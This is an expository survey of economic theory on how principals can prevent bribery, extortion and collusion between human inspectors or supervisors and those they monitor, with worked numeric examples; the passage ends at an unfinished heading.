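Tax inspectors have many ways to overstate what someone owes. *Anticorruption reforms, tax evasion, and the role of harassment* mentions disallowing legitimate deductions and misreporting a taxpayer's characteristics, and cites evidence that Russian officials could arbitrarily change the tax liabilities of very small businesses.

Hindriks, Keen and Muthoo (1999), in *Corruption, extortion and evasion*, study tax inspectors who can overstate a taxpayer's income as well as understate it. They find that under typical tax collection schemes, evasion and corruption favour the rich. The richest taxpayers save the most by bribing an inspector to understate their income. They are also the hardest to extort, because an inspector cannot credibly claim that someone near the top of the income range earns much more.

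To collect a progressive tax without evasion or corruption, the state may have to pay inspectors a commission for reporting high incomes but not low ones. Suppose the tax is 10 on a low income and 50 on a high one. A high earner would pay up to 40 for a false report of low income, so the commission on an honest report may have to be close to 40 if penalties are weak. If the two taxes were 20 and 30, a commission of 10 would be enough. Honest collection therefore costs more when the tax redistributes more, a conflict between equity and efficiency that Hindriks and colleagues believe earlier work had missed. The commission also gives inspectors a reason to overstate low incomes, so the state still needs to check their reports.

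### Tolerating bribes to prevent extortion

Polinsky and Shavell recommend tolerating extortion in some cases to stop bribery. In *Bribery vs. extortion* (2008), a draft of a paper published in 2010, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun conclude that an employer should never tolerate extortion but may do well to tolerate bribery.

In Khalil and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to make an effort. A worker who does so sometimes produces a high output, which proves the effort, while a shirker always produces a low one. After a low output, the employer sends a supervisor, who either learns whether the worker made an effort or finds nothing. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge any alone. With the worker's help, the supervisor can forge proof of effort. They compare this with a blood test after a car accident, where a police officer can easily substitute a clean sample if the driver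 cooperates.

Suppose the worker earns a bonus of 100 if the supervisor reports proof of effort. When the supervisor finds no proof, the two would like to forge it and share the bonus. The employer could stop this by paying the supervisor 100 for reporting that there was none. But then a supervisor who does find proof can threaten to hide it and collect that 100 unless the worker pays.

The employer can remove both temptations by paying the worker the full bonus even when the supervisor finds nothing, and paying the supervisor nothing for such a report. But this also benefits shirkers. If the supervisor discovers the truth 60% of the time, a shirker goes undetected 40% of the time and expects a bonus of 40. If the employer instead pays only for proof and allows the forgery, and the worker and supervisor split the bonus equally, the shirker expects only 20. The bribe mostly penalizes shirkers,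 because hard-working employees often produce a high output and never meet the supervisor. But extortion takes money from workers after they have done what the employer wanted.

The advantage of tolerating bribery depends on how the worker and the supervisor divide the bonus. A worker with all the bargaining power would pay the supervisor almost nothing, and the employer would gain nothing by allowing the bribe. The conflict disappears if the two cannot forge evidence even by cooperating. The employer then does not need to reward the supervisor for finding nothing, so the supervisor gains nothing by hiding proof of effort.

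Khalil and colleagues trace their disagreement with Polinsky and Shavell to the latter's assumption that honest outsiders are available. Polinsky and Shavell's state has incorruptible investigators and can decide how hard they look for each kind of corruption. If θ is also small, so that few innocent people are at risk, extortion does little damage. In Khalil and colleagues' model, the employer has only the supervisor to rely on. In a 2006 draft, they acknowledge that honest investigators who could detect and punish corruption would make it possible to eliminate bribery too. The two papers sometimes agree, since Polinsky and Shavell's main example also ends with bribery and no extortion.

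An appeals process could supply the missing outsider, but only if the people hearing appeals believe victims. Khalil and colleagues quote J. S. Furnivall's account of colonial Burma, where people who paid bribes naturally did not complain, and officials suspected that those who complained of extortion were acting from malice. This weakens the earlier hope that framing would be easier to discover than bribery because framing has a victim.

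### Changing the fines instead

Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, argue that the choice between bribery and extortion is less stark than these papers suggest, because the state can also change the fines for the offence. In their model, firms choose how much to pollute and can appeal against an inspector's report. An appeal costs L and succeeds with probability x, and the firm gets its costs back if it wins. An inspector can therefore demand up to L(1 − x)/x on top of the correct fine before the firm would rather appeal.

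If an appeal costs 20 and succeeds half the time, the inspector can extort 20 from a firm. Suppose the state wants the firm to lose 30 for a small discharge and 80 for a large one, and the firm owns 90. With fines of 30 and 80, the firm loses 50 for the small discharge and all 90 for the large one, so the large discharge costs it only 40 more, not the intended 50. Lowering both fines by 20 restores the intended losses. Bribery makes the firm's payments rise too slowly with pollution, so the state has to make the fines rise more steeply instead, and may have to lower the fine for small discharges so that firms can still pay the fine for large ones.

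Polinsky and Shavell could not use this remedy against bribery, because their fine is already at its maximum. Mishra and Mookherjee can, because their fine varies with the amount of pollution. But they also assume that the state can recover the lost revenue by cutting inspectors' salaries, or even by charging for the job, since inspectors will make up the difference in bribes. If inspectors have too little money to pay in advance, the state loses revenue. Where bribery remains, inspectors report the lowest possible pollution for every firm. The firms still face the right incentives, but the government cannot learn from the reports how much they pollute.

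## How can a principal stop a monitor from colluding with those it watches?

In an example Tirole gave in 1985, an employer does best not to hire a supervisor who can be bribed. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the supervisor, an engineer, samples them and reports to the employer, who sees only that the pieces arrive. Once the worker and the engineer can pay each other in secret, the employer learns nothing from the reports, whatever it pays. If the employer pays less for faulty pieces, the two hide the faults. If it pays the engineer for reporting faults, the worker makes more of them and the two share the reward.

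Tirole's 1986 article changed what the supervisor observes, and in this second model a corruptible supervisor is worth hiring after all. Most later work on collusion starts from this model.

### Tirole's three-tier model

Mookherjee describes a model in which an owner (the principal) employs a worker and a supervisor. Revenue is the worker's effort plus the productivity of the job, which is high or low by luck. The owner sees only revenue, so a worker with a productive job can slack off and blame bad luck.

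The owner first announces how the worker's and the supervisor's pay will depend on revenue and on the supervisor's report. The worker learns the productivity and chooses an effort. The supervisor either obtains proof of the productivity or finds nothing, and the worker knows whether the supervisor has proof. The evidence is hard, so the supervisor can suppress proof but cannot fabricate it. Before the supervisor reports, the two can make a side contract, which Tirole assumes they both keep.

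An invented example shows what the monitor and the worker have to bargain over. Suppose revenue equals the worker's effort, plus 40 when productivity is high, and an effort of a costs the worker a²/200. The most efficient effort is then 100, which costs the worker 50. When productivity is low, the owner can get that effort by paying 50 for a revenue of 100. But when productivity is high, the worker can produce the same revenue with an effort of 60, which costs only 18, and keep the other 32. So to get an effort of 100 when productivity is high, the owner has to leave the worker a rent of 32.

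An honest supervisor on a flat salary would report any proof of high productivity, saving the owner that 32. A corruptible one would hide the proof, because the worker would pay up to 32 for silence and the supervisor would lose nothing by keeping quiet.

The best contract in Tirole's model combines two remedies. The owner rewards the supervisor for proof of high productivity, and also reduces the rent the worker gains by hiding it. For example, if the owner asks for an effort of only 80 when productivity is low, and pays 32 for it, a worker who hides high productivity gains 24 instead of 32. The supervisor's reward can then be smaller. But when productivity is low, the firm produces 20 less, while the worker saves only 18 in effort.

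How much the owner relies on each remedy depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral supervisor accepts a salary cut equal to the average reward, so collusion costs the owner nothing. The owner in effect sells the firm to the supervisor, much as Becker and Stigler would have let private enforcers keep the fines. A risk-averse supervisor wants compensation for an income that varies with the evidence found, so the owner relies more on weakening the worker's incentives. If the supervisor will bear no risk, the owner cannot offer a reward and so cannot leave the worker any rent, and output and profit fall. Even then, a supervisor who costs nothing is worth having, because the worker also wants the owner to see proof of low productivity.

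### How large the reward must be

The reward of 80 that stops bribery at the plant follows from a general condition. If L is what the owner loses when the inspector reports, and k the share of a bribe that reaches the inspector, the reward r must satisfy

r ≥ kL = 0.8 × 100 = 80

While owners keep breaking the rule, an inspection finds evidence with probability 0.25, so the principal expects to pay 0.25 × 80 = 20 in rewards per inspection. If owners stop because a report is almost certain, the principal pays no rewards.

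A stake that the inspector loses if exposed can replace part of the reward. If the stake is X and the probability of exposure is p, the condition becomes r + pX ≥ kL. With a stake of 800 and an exposure probability of 0.05, the expected loss is 40, and a reward of 40 is enough.

The reward also has an upper limit, for the same reason that the employer in Tirole's 1985 example could not pay for reports of faults. An inspector who received more than 125 per report could pay an owner 125 to commit a violation and be caught. A fifth of that payment would be lost in the transfer, and the remaining 100 would cover the owner's loss. A reward between 80 and 125 prevents both kinds of deal. If secret payments lost nothing, only a reward of exactly 100 would prevent both.

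All this assumes that the inspector has already looked. The owner might instead pay the inspector not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) calls this ex ante collusion. Before the visit, the owner expects to lose 25 and would pay up to that much, which is worth 20 to the inspector. A reward of 80 also earns the inspector 20 on average. But if a search takes effort worth 3, the inspector nets only 17 by searching and prefers the bribe. To prevent this, the reward has to rise to 92. The extra 12 is the value of the effort divided by the chance that a search finds something. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information, the same conditions that keep the extra reward small.

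### Why the principal can usually plan for honest reports

Tirole showed that, in his model, a principal gains nothing by letting bribery happen and allowing for it in salaries and fines, because some scheme that prevents bribery does at least as well. Economists call this the collusion-proofness principle.

In theory, the principal can copy the secret deal and make it official. Suppose the owner and the inspector would settle on a bribe of 50, of which 40 reaches the inspector. The principal can reduce the owner's penalty to 50 and pay the inspector 40 for reporting, which leaves both as well off as the bribe would have. They then have no reason to make a side deal, because the owner would pay at most 50 for silence and the inspector would receive only 40 of it, the same as the reward. The principal gains the 10 that would have been lost in the transfer and also learns about the violation.

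The principal can do this only if it knows what deal the two would make and can offer the same terms to the same people. The principle can fail when a bribe varies between people whom the principal cannot tell apart, or with facts the principal cannot observe. Economists have found that some collusion is worth tolerating in these cases.

### Giving the watched party less to hide

The second remedy in Tirole's model has had more influence on the study of regulation than the first. Suppose a government pays a firm a fixed price of 100 for a service, and the agency supervising the firm discovers that the service costs only 70 to provide. The firm would pay up to 30 to keep the agency quiet. If the contract let the firm keep only half of any difference between price and cost, it would pay at most 15, but it would also have half as much reason to reduce its costs. Economists call the fixed-price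 contract high-powered and the shared one low-powered.

Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) develops this into a theory of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is meant to police. They find that the best response to the threat of capture is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. If the agency might protect producers, this means giving the regulated firms low-powered contracts. If the pressure comes from consumer groups, it may mean setting one uniform price for all of a firm's products, so that there is no special price to lobby for. They also find that a group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature ignorant than when it benefits from informing it. This makes sense if evidence is hard, because an agency can help the first kind of group by staying silent.

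Penalties are harder to reduce when they are meant to deter a forbidden activity. If the principal halves the plant owner's loss to 50, a reward of 40 is enough and the expected cost per inspection falls from 20 to 10. But the owner's expected loss per visit also falls, from 25 to 12.5, the same as when every discovery ended in a bribe of 50. The principal also controls only part of the loss. If most of the 100 is profit from an activity that a report would end, the owner will pay for silence however small the fine.

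A principal can also give a monitor less to sell by leaving it fewer decisions. An inspector who must send every sample to the laboratory is less worth bribing than one who chooses which samples to send. In an earlier working paper with almost the same title, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), Laffont and Tirole argue that restrictions on a regulator's powers affect how far it sides with interest groups. Tirole had already suggested in 1985 that fear of collusion helps to explain why large organisations run on impersonal rules. For example, a foreman may have no authority to excuse an absence even when only he knows whether it was justified. The rule wastes his knowledge, but it also removes workers' reason to bribe him for an excuse.

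Much of what monitors receive for their silence is not money. Tirole's examples include workers who keep the peace for a lenient foreman and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. These favours depend on trust, so he expected organisations to keep relationships short between supervisors and the people they supervise. He pointed to French civil servants who move between posts, outside consultants and the anonymous referees of academic journals. Rotation has a drawback, because supervisors who stay longer usually understand more about what they are monitoring.

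De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with lucrative jobs rather than bribes because everyone can see the reward. Regulators still in office then know that the firm keeps its side of the bargain, which they could not learn from hidden payments. They also find that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the regulator reported. Such a rule could, for example, bar only regulators who had given the firm a clean report.

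### When the monitor's word is the only evidence

If evidence is soft, meaning it can't be verified, the monitor and the watched party can agree on any report. They will choose the one for which the principal pays them most in total, whatever the truth is, so the principal learns nothing. Tirole argued that a supervisor becomes less useful as evidence becomes less verifiable. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) concludes that supervision in Tirole's model is worthless when evidence is entirely soft.

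*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that this is true only if the colluders have no secrets from each other. In its model, a producer knows its own cost, a supervisor receives an imperfect signal of that cost, and the principal observes neither. The supervisor offers the producer a take-it-or-leave-it side contract. Because the supervisor doesn't know the exact cost, it cannot tell how little the producer would accept, and it sometimes gives up part of the joint gain to avoid overpaying. The principal can exploit these imperfect deals to get some of the supervisor's information.

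The effect of such secrets is easiest to see at the plant, although the evidence there is hard. Suppose a report would cost the owner either 100 or 40, with equal probability, and the inspector does not know which. Demanding 40 always succeeds and is worth 32 to the inspector, while demanding 100 succeeds half the time and is worth 40 on average, so the inspector demands 100. If the inspector reports owners who refuse, half of all discoveries end in a report even though the principal pays no reward.

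In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, the most valuable supervisor is therefore one who knows something about the producer's cost, but not everything. A supervisor who knows the cost exactly is useless because the two can collude perfectly, and one who knows nothing is also useless. When the producer has more bargaining power, the side contract tends to waste less of the joint gain, but the principal can design the official contract to undo that power.

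Faure-Grimaud and colleagues criticise earlier models for assuming that side contracts are costly without explaining why. The plant example makes the same assumption by having a fifth of each bribe lost. Without that loss, the reward would have to be 100. In their model, side contracts are costly because the colluders lack information about each other, and the principal can influence that cost.

They also find that the principal loses nothing by delegating, that is, by contracting only with the supervisor and leaving the supervisor to contract with the producer. A principal who dealt with the producer directly could promise it a better outcome for refusing to collude, but this would only force the supervisor to offer a more efficient side contract, so the principal would gain nothing. However, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues cite work by Celik (2001) in which the supervisor has a different kind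 of information and direct contracting is strictly better.

### Keeping the briber guessing

If the principal benefits when colluders keep secrets from each other, it could try to create such secrets. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) propose that the principal vary monitors' incentives at random and disclose each monitor's incentives only to that monitor. Someone who wants to bribe a monitor then does not know how much to offer.

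Their simplest model uses pay that a monitor loses if dismissed, as in Becker and Stigler. Suppose the owner gains 40 from the forbidden activity and loses 100 if reported. The monitor always notices the activity, a false report is discovered with probability 0.05, and the monitor receives the full value of any bribe. The owner makes a single bribe offer.

With the same pay for every inspector, the principal needs a premium of 40/0.05 = 800. An inspector then refuses any bribe up to 40, and a larger one would cost the owner more than the activity brings in. Now suppose the principal secretly gives the premium of 800 to 40% of inspectors and nothing to the other 60%. The owner has these choices:

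| Owner's choice | Who accepts the bribe | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the rule | – | 0 |
| Break it, offer nothing | nobody | 40 − 100 = −60 |
| Break it, offer slightly more than 0 | the 60% without a premium | 40 − 0.4 × 100 = 0 |
| Break it, offer slightly more than 40 | everyone | 40 − 40 = 0 |

Breaking the rule never gains the owner anything, yet the average premium has dropped from 800 to 320. The principal can save still more by using many different premiums. In the cheapest scheme, the share of inspectors who receive a premium of w or less is

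F(w) = (100 − 40)/(100 − 0.05w)

so 60% still get nothing, the rest get various amounts up to 800, and the average is about 187.

With two pay levels, the principal saves a share 1 − π/L of the cost, where π is the owner's gain from the offence. The saving is 60% here, but it would be only 10% if the owner gained 90. Random pay therefore saves less when the offence is more profitable.

Ortner and Chassang compare the scheme to undercover policing. In New York's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who knows that some inspectors are police officers can either offer a small bribe and risk arrest, or offer enough to tempt any inspector and lose the profit from bribery.

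The main limit of random pay is that monitors may already differ in ways that a briber cannot see. Some feel guiltier about taking bribes than others, or fear exposure more. Ortner and Chassang show that random pay can then either reduce or increase crime, depending on how this reluctance is distributed. If most monitors are fairly reluctant, few may accept bribes under equal pay, while random pay leaves some with so little to lose that they become cheap to bribe. A principal seldom knows the distribution. Ortner and Chassang prove that some randomness helps if, under equal pay, the offender's best bribe offer is at most half of what the offender would lose from a report.

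The principal must also pay the premiums it promised, although it would save money by secretly giving every inspector the low wage. A fixed total budget for premiums removes that temptation. Inspectors must not be able to prove what they earn, or a briber could ask to see a payslip. Inspectors may also find a pay lottery unfair and become more willing to take bribes. For this reason, Ortner and Chassang prefer to vary how closely the principal checks each inspector, which does not affect honest inspectors' pay.

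A principal who tries such a scheme cannot judge it by the total number of reports, which may fall because there is less crime or because more inspectors are taking bribes. Ortner and Chassang show that any combination of the two is possible. But a principal who already uses several pay levels can compare the share of visits that end in a report at each level. Suppose the share is 2% for inspectors with no premium, 5% with a premium of 400, and 12% with a premium of 800. Moving some inspectors off the 400 premium, half to 0 and half to 800, leaves the budget unchanged. If owners went on behaving as before, those inspectors would file reports on 7% of visits instead of 5%. Ortner and Chassang prove that a small change in that direction reduces crime, because it makes bribes fail more often. The principal doesn't need to estimate the crime rate or anyone's reluctance, but the method works only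 for small steps, and owners must have time to adjust before the next one.

### When some collusion is worth tolerating

Khalil and colleagues argue for allowing bribery because stopping it can enable extortion. This is one exception to the collusion-proofness principle. Che and colleagues find another, in which collusion corrects the supervisor's mistakes. In their model, a firm employs two workers on a joint project, and a supervisor reports whether each one worked. The supervisor is sometimes incompetent and then sees a random result. If the supervisor is competent 60% of the time, two workers who both worked hard will both appear to have shirked 10% of the time.

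The firm sets pay so that each worker prefers to work if the other does. A finding that both shirked is then almost certainly an error, and punishing them for it would only make effort less worthwhile. The firm does better to let the workers and the supervisor collude to report that both worked, or to pay the workers as if they had. Che and colleagues show that this is the best contract when the supervisor is moderately accurate. A very accurate supervisor makes too few mistakes to justify this leniency, and it has no advantage when there is only one worker. They also cite papers by Yeon-Koo Che (1995) and by Olsen and Torsvik (1998) in which the principal gains from some collusion even with hard evidence.

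A simpler reason to tolerate collusion is that some monitors are honest. In a 1996 model by Kofman and Lawarrée, which Che and colleagues summarise, the principal cannot tell honest monitors from dishonest ones. It must therefore offer all of them a reward large enough to stop bribery, whereas bribes go only to the dishonest, so it cannot match the bribes at the same cost. When most monitors are honest, tolerating collusion is cheaper than preventing it.

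At the plant, a reward of 80 per report changes the behaviour only of corrupt inspectors, but honest inspectors collect it too. If a share h of inspectors is honest, each additional report therefore costs the principal 80/(1 − h), which is 80 if all inspectors are corrupt, 160 if half are honest and 800 if 90% are. A tax authority that recovers 100 from each additional report should pay the reward only if at least 80% of its inspectors are corrupt. If a missed violation does 10,000 worth of damage, the reward is worth paying unless more than 99% of inspectors are honest.

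## Are several monitors harder to capture than one?

A reward of 80 per report is expensive partly because honest inspectors collect it too. If the principal sends two inspectors to the plant, it can promise a smaller reward that it rarely has to pay.

### Two inspectors with the same evidence

Suppose both inspectors find the evidence and either can report it. The owner loses 100 if at least one of them reports, so bribing only one gains the owner nothing. The owner will pay at most 100 for both, or 50 each, and a bribe of 50 is worth 40 to the inspector who receives it.

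The principal now announces that an inspector who reports alone will receive 41, and that one who stays silent while a colleague reports will lose 41. If both report, neither receives anything. Each inspector faces these payoffs:

| | Colleague reports | Colleague stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports | 0 | 41 |
| Inspector takes the bribe | 40 − 41 = −1 | 40 |

Each inspector does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report and the principal pays no reward. An uneven split of the 100 would not help the owner, because the inspector offered less than 50 would have even more reason to report. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other although both would do better if neither did.

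The scheme comes from *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) and needs only small penalties. A single inspector offered a bribe worth 80, with a 5% chance of exposure, would have to stand to lose 1,600 to be deterred. Under the scheme, a penalty of 41 is enough, because a colleague who has seen the same evidence is almost certain to expose the lie.

Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that such schemes are rare because they double the cost of supervision. While owners keep breaking the rule, sending a second inspector saves money if the extra visit costs less than the average of 20 in rewards that a single inspector would collect per visit. Once owners obey, there are no rewards to save, so the second visit only adds to the cost.

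They also assume that supervision takes no effort. If it does, each inspector may be tempted to leave the search to the other, because a reward for lone reporters pays nothing to an inspector whose colleague always finds the evidence. The penalty restores some of the motive to search, since an inspector who never looks will be contradicted on a quarter of visits and lose about 10 per visit on average. But an honest inspector who looks and misses the evidence pays the same penalty.

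### When the inspectors collude with each other

The scheme works only as long as the inspectors distrust each other. If they can agree to stay silent and trust each other to do so, they bargain with the owner as one person. The owner will still pay up to 100, which is worth 80 to the pair. If both report, they get nothing, and if only one does, the pair's gain of 41 is cancelled by a loss of 41. To outbid the owner, the principal would have to pay the pair 80 for a joint report, which is what a single inspector would have cost, plus a second salary.

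No court would enforce the inspectors' agreement, but the prospect of future bribes might make them keep it. Suppose that after each bribe there is a probability m that the same two inspectors will share another, and that a betrayal ends their cooperation for good. Staying silent is then worth 40/(1 − m) to each, counting future bribes, while reporting brings 41 once. Each inspector earns more by staying silent if m is more than about 2.4%. If the principal raised the reward for a lone report to 100, which costs nothing unless someone collects it, a 60% chance of sharing another bribe would still be enough to keep both quiet.

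Kofman and Lawarrée accept that repeated interaction makes collusion more likely and that the principal must keep the two supervisors from communicating. They think a government or large company can do this because it has many supervisors to choose from. Random pairing would make repeat meetings rare, though it would help less in an office where everyone soon hears who betrayed whom. In the survey *Corruption and Development* (1997), Bardhan gives the example of Singapore, which had its customs agents work in pairs, but warns that teams may also cause delays or collude to demand larger bribes.

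### Sending the second inspector only sometimes

Sending a second inspector after only some of the clean reports saves money, but Kofman and Lawarrée show that it can fail to prevent bribery, however much the penalty is raised to compensate. If inspectors don't know whether they are the first or the second to visit, and each expects the other to take bribes, nobody reports a violation and nobody is ever penalized.

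In their model, always telling the second inspector that a colleague has already filed a clean report doesn't help. The second inspector then knows that the colleague took a bribe, and will stay silent only for a payment at least as large as the reward for exposing it. But that reward cannot exceed the owner's 100, so the owner can match it.

Their solution is to tell only some of the second inspectors, so the owner cannot know whether a small bribe will be enough. Suppose inspectors receive the full value of any bribe, and the principal orders a second visit after half of all clean reports and tells half of those second inspectors. A reward of 90 and a penalty above 210 then rule out bribery. If only a fifth of clean reports led to a second visit, a reward of 95 would require a penalty above 805.

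Kofman and Lawarrée call the original failure a knife-edge result because it depends on the reward never exceeding what the owner can pay. At the plant, where a fifth of every bribe is lost, the owner cannot match a reward above 80, so the principal can tell each second inspector that they are second. If half of all clean reports lead to a second visit, the owner will pay the first inspector a bribe of at most 50. That bribe is worth 40 to the inspector, and a penalty of 80 is enough to deter them from taking it.

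A second inspector can help even if corrupt. In *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement* (Mishra, 2000), an offender who has bribed one officer may meet another who also wants a bribe. Suppose the fine is 100, officers receive the full value of any bribe, and they have the same bargaining power as offenders. A lone officer will report honestly only if the reward for doing so is at least 100. If a second officer would catch the offender half the time, a reward of 60 is enough. The second officer would settle for a bribe of 80, halfway between the reward and the fine, so the offender expects to pay another 40 later. The offender would therefore pay the first officer at most 60 to stay silent, which is no more than the reward for reporting.

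Mishra assumes that the officers do not collude with each other. He finds that officers working side by side tend to be less corrupt than officers in a chain, where one watches the other, but that society is not always better off, because the extra effort has a cost too.

### Giving each monitor part of the evidence

In the prisoner's dilemma, both inspectors know everything. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) consider regulators who each monitor only part of what a firm does. This makes it harder to agree on a bribe, as random pay does in Ortner and Chassang's scheme, but here the monitor, rather than the briber, has incomplete information.

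Suppose one inspector tests the plant's air and another tests its water. The owner loses 70 if one inspector reports pollution and 100 if both do. Hiding a bad air test then saves the owner 70 if the water is clean, but only 30 if the water inspector reports pollution.

A single inspector who ran both tests would know how much silence was worth, and the principal would need to offer rewards of 56 for one bad test and 80 for two. An inspector who tests only the air doesn't know the water result, and the owner has an incentive to claim that it is bad. The air inspector can therefore be certain of a deal only by asking for a bribe of no more than 30, which is worth 24 to the inspector. The principal then needs to offer only 24 for each bad test, or 48 if both are bad.

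However, an inspector willing to risk a refusal might ask for 70, and a reward of 24 would not prevent that. Laffont and Martimort's result has a similar condition. Competition between regulators makes collusion easier to prevent when the regulators propose deals that the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. The advantage also disappears if the inspectors share information before approaching the owner.

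Splitting powers over one firm has a drawback even if nobody takes bribes. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that with two regulators instead of one, the firm keeps less rent but also operates less efficiently. Martimort argues that governments use several regulators because governments have only a limited ability to commit themselves, which can make the loss of efficiency worth accepting.

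### An occasional outsider

Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish internal auditors, who collude but cost nothing, from external auditors, who cost money but do not collude. A principal can use the internal auditor for regular work and send the external one to check some of the clean reports.

At the plant, suppose an incorruptible outsider checks a share q of clean reports, and an inspector caught lying loses a stake of X. The owner knows that the evidence may come out anyway, and so pays at most 100(1 − q) for silence. The inspector refuses if

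qX ≥ 0.8 × 100(1 − q)

With a stake of 800, the outsider has to check only one clean report in eleven. If the principal doubled the owner's loss to 200, the owner would offer a larger bribe, and the outsider would have to check one in six. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, harsher punishment of a manager likewise raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. They conclude that maximum deterrence is not desirable, even if there is no limit on punishment.

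They assume the external auditor is honest. Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, shows how an outside auditor may hide bad news without a bribe, in the hope of being hired again. The manager must be able to threaten dismissal, and the threat is credible only if shareholders would not take the dismissal as a sign of trouble. Auditors who do other work for the firm are therefore easier to control, because the manager could have dismissed them for some other reason. Collusion is also more likely if the audit market is uncompetitive or the auditor is subordinate to the manager.

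Bonuses for honest reports work poorly in this case, because they make the job more valuable and the auditor more anxious to keep it. Acemoglu finds that a flat fee combined with legal penalties works better. It would also help if the plant owner had no say in who hires or pays the auditor.

Some agencies cannot use outside monitors. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) give the example of the American tax authority, whose staff may not release tax returns outside the Treasury, and suggest that its own supervisors could check one another instead.

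### Whose agreement is necessary?

Adding officials can make bribery either cheaper or more expensive, depending on whether the briber needs all of them or only one. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, worked this out for officials who sell permits. Suppose 100 firms want to open, and the value of opening is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A corrupt official who controls every permit earns the most by demanding 50, and half the firms pay. If each firm needs permits from two officials who set their bribes separately, each official demands about 33. Neither considers that a higher demand also leaves fewer firms to pay the other official.

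| Who can approve | Total bribe | Share of firms that open |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 50 | 50% |
| Two officials, both needed | 67 | 33% |
| Five officials, all needed | 83 | 17% |
| Two officials, either sufficient | close to 0 | almost 100% |

When a firm needs permits from two officials, it pays more in total than it would to a single official, but the two officials together collect less than the single official would. Bardhan adds that the problem grows when new officials can invent further permits. He reports that Shleifer and Vishny used this argument to explain the harm corruption did in post-Communist Russia. The Communist Party had centralised bribes, but ministries and local governments later each set their own.

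An honest business does best when either official can issue the permit. As Bardhan recounts, Susan Rose-Ackerman proposed in 1978 that officials should have competing jurisdictions, so that an applicant who gets poor service from one can go to another. If the officials find it hard to collude, competition drives bribes towards zero. It may also make them lazy, since an applicant who is tired of waiting will go elsewhere instead of complaining to a superior.

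To make hiding a violation expensive, the principal should let any inspector report it, so that the plant owner has to bribe all of them. If any one inspector could issue a certificate that closed the case, the owner would only have to bribe the cheapest. Rose-Ackerman suggested overlapping jurisdictions in 1994 for cases in which officials might give away what belongs to the state, because a briber would then have to persuade everyone involved. Bardhan mentions reports that police corruption fell in the United States because local, state and federal agencies were all involved in controlling illegal drugs.

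The same reasoning applies to governments. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, find that checks and balances protect voters if the executive and the legislature have opposing interests and each needs the other's consent to set policy, because each can then block the other's abuses. Without that requirement, separating powers can leave voters worse off. In an earlier version, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), they warn of a "common pool" problem, in which each body takes from the same public funds without regard to the total. They add that, to prevent the two bodies from colluding, parliamentary systems need suitable rules for appointing governments.

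### Blocked decisions and false accusations

Requiring several officials to agree also gives each of them the power to obstruct. Bardhan repeats a story about a senior official in New Delhi who could not promise to move a file faster but could stop it at once. Governments often create multiple vetoes to restrain corrupt officials, but officials can then demand bribes for not using them.

Following work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, *Multiregulation and Development* treats the choice as a trade-off between accepting bad decisions and rejecting good ones. It cites American merger control as an arrangement in which one objector is enough, since the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can each contest a merger.

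The trade-off is easy to calculate for inspectors. Suppose each inspector clears a guilty owner 20% of the time, through error or bribery, and accuses an innocent one 5% of the time. If the two inspectors' failures are independent, the results are:

| Rule for penalising the owner | Guilty owners who escape | Innocent owners penalised |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two can accuse | 4% | 9.75% |
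| Both must accuse | 36% | 0.25% |

If the inspectors always failed together, because they shared a bribe or had the same faulty instrument, all three rules would give the result in the top row.

If either inspector can accuse alone, an innocent owner also faces two possible extortionists instead of one. If each has a 5% chance per visit of extorting 50, the expected loss for an owner who obeys the law rises from 2.5 to 5. The reward for lone reporters makes this worse when evidence is soft, because an inspector who invents a violation collects 41 and the honest colleague who saw nothing pays the penalty. Kofman and Lawarrée avoid the problem by assuming that a truthful supervisor has proof and a lying one does not. Requiring both inspectors to accuse before the principal acts would prevent either from carrying out a threat alone, but a guilty owner would then have to bribe only one of them.

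With hard evidence, the principal can avoid much of this trade-off by letting any inspector open a case and having someone else test the evidence before any penalty is imposed. The person who tests it must not be able to drop the case alone, or the owner will bribe that person. Separating the roles also works only if inspectors cannot make lasting deals with one another, and if an inspector proved wrong by a colleague's evidence loses more than the bribe was worth. Under these conditions, the extra inspector is well worth the cost wherever violations are dangerous. For example, when a missed violation does 10,000 of damage and inspectors find a violation on a quarter of visits, a second visit that costs 20 pays for itself if it prevents a bribe after one discovery in 125.

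## Can members of a corrupt group be induced to report one another?

Everyone who takes part in a secret deal is a witness to it. The principal can try to turn one of these witnesses into an informant by offering leniency, which is reduced or cancelled punishment for a member of a colluding group who reports the group. Hiring a second inspector instead adds a salary, and an owner with enough money may bribe both inspectors. Most of the theory and evidence on leniency concerns cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Since 1978, the US Department of Justice has let cartel members escape criminal sanctions by reporting their cartel.

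### A game of trust

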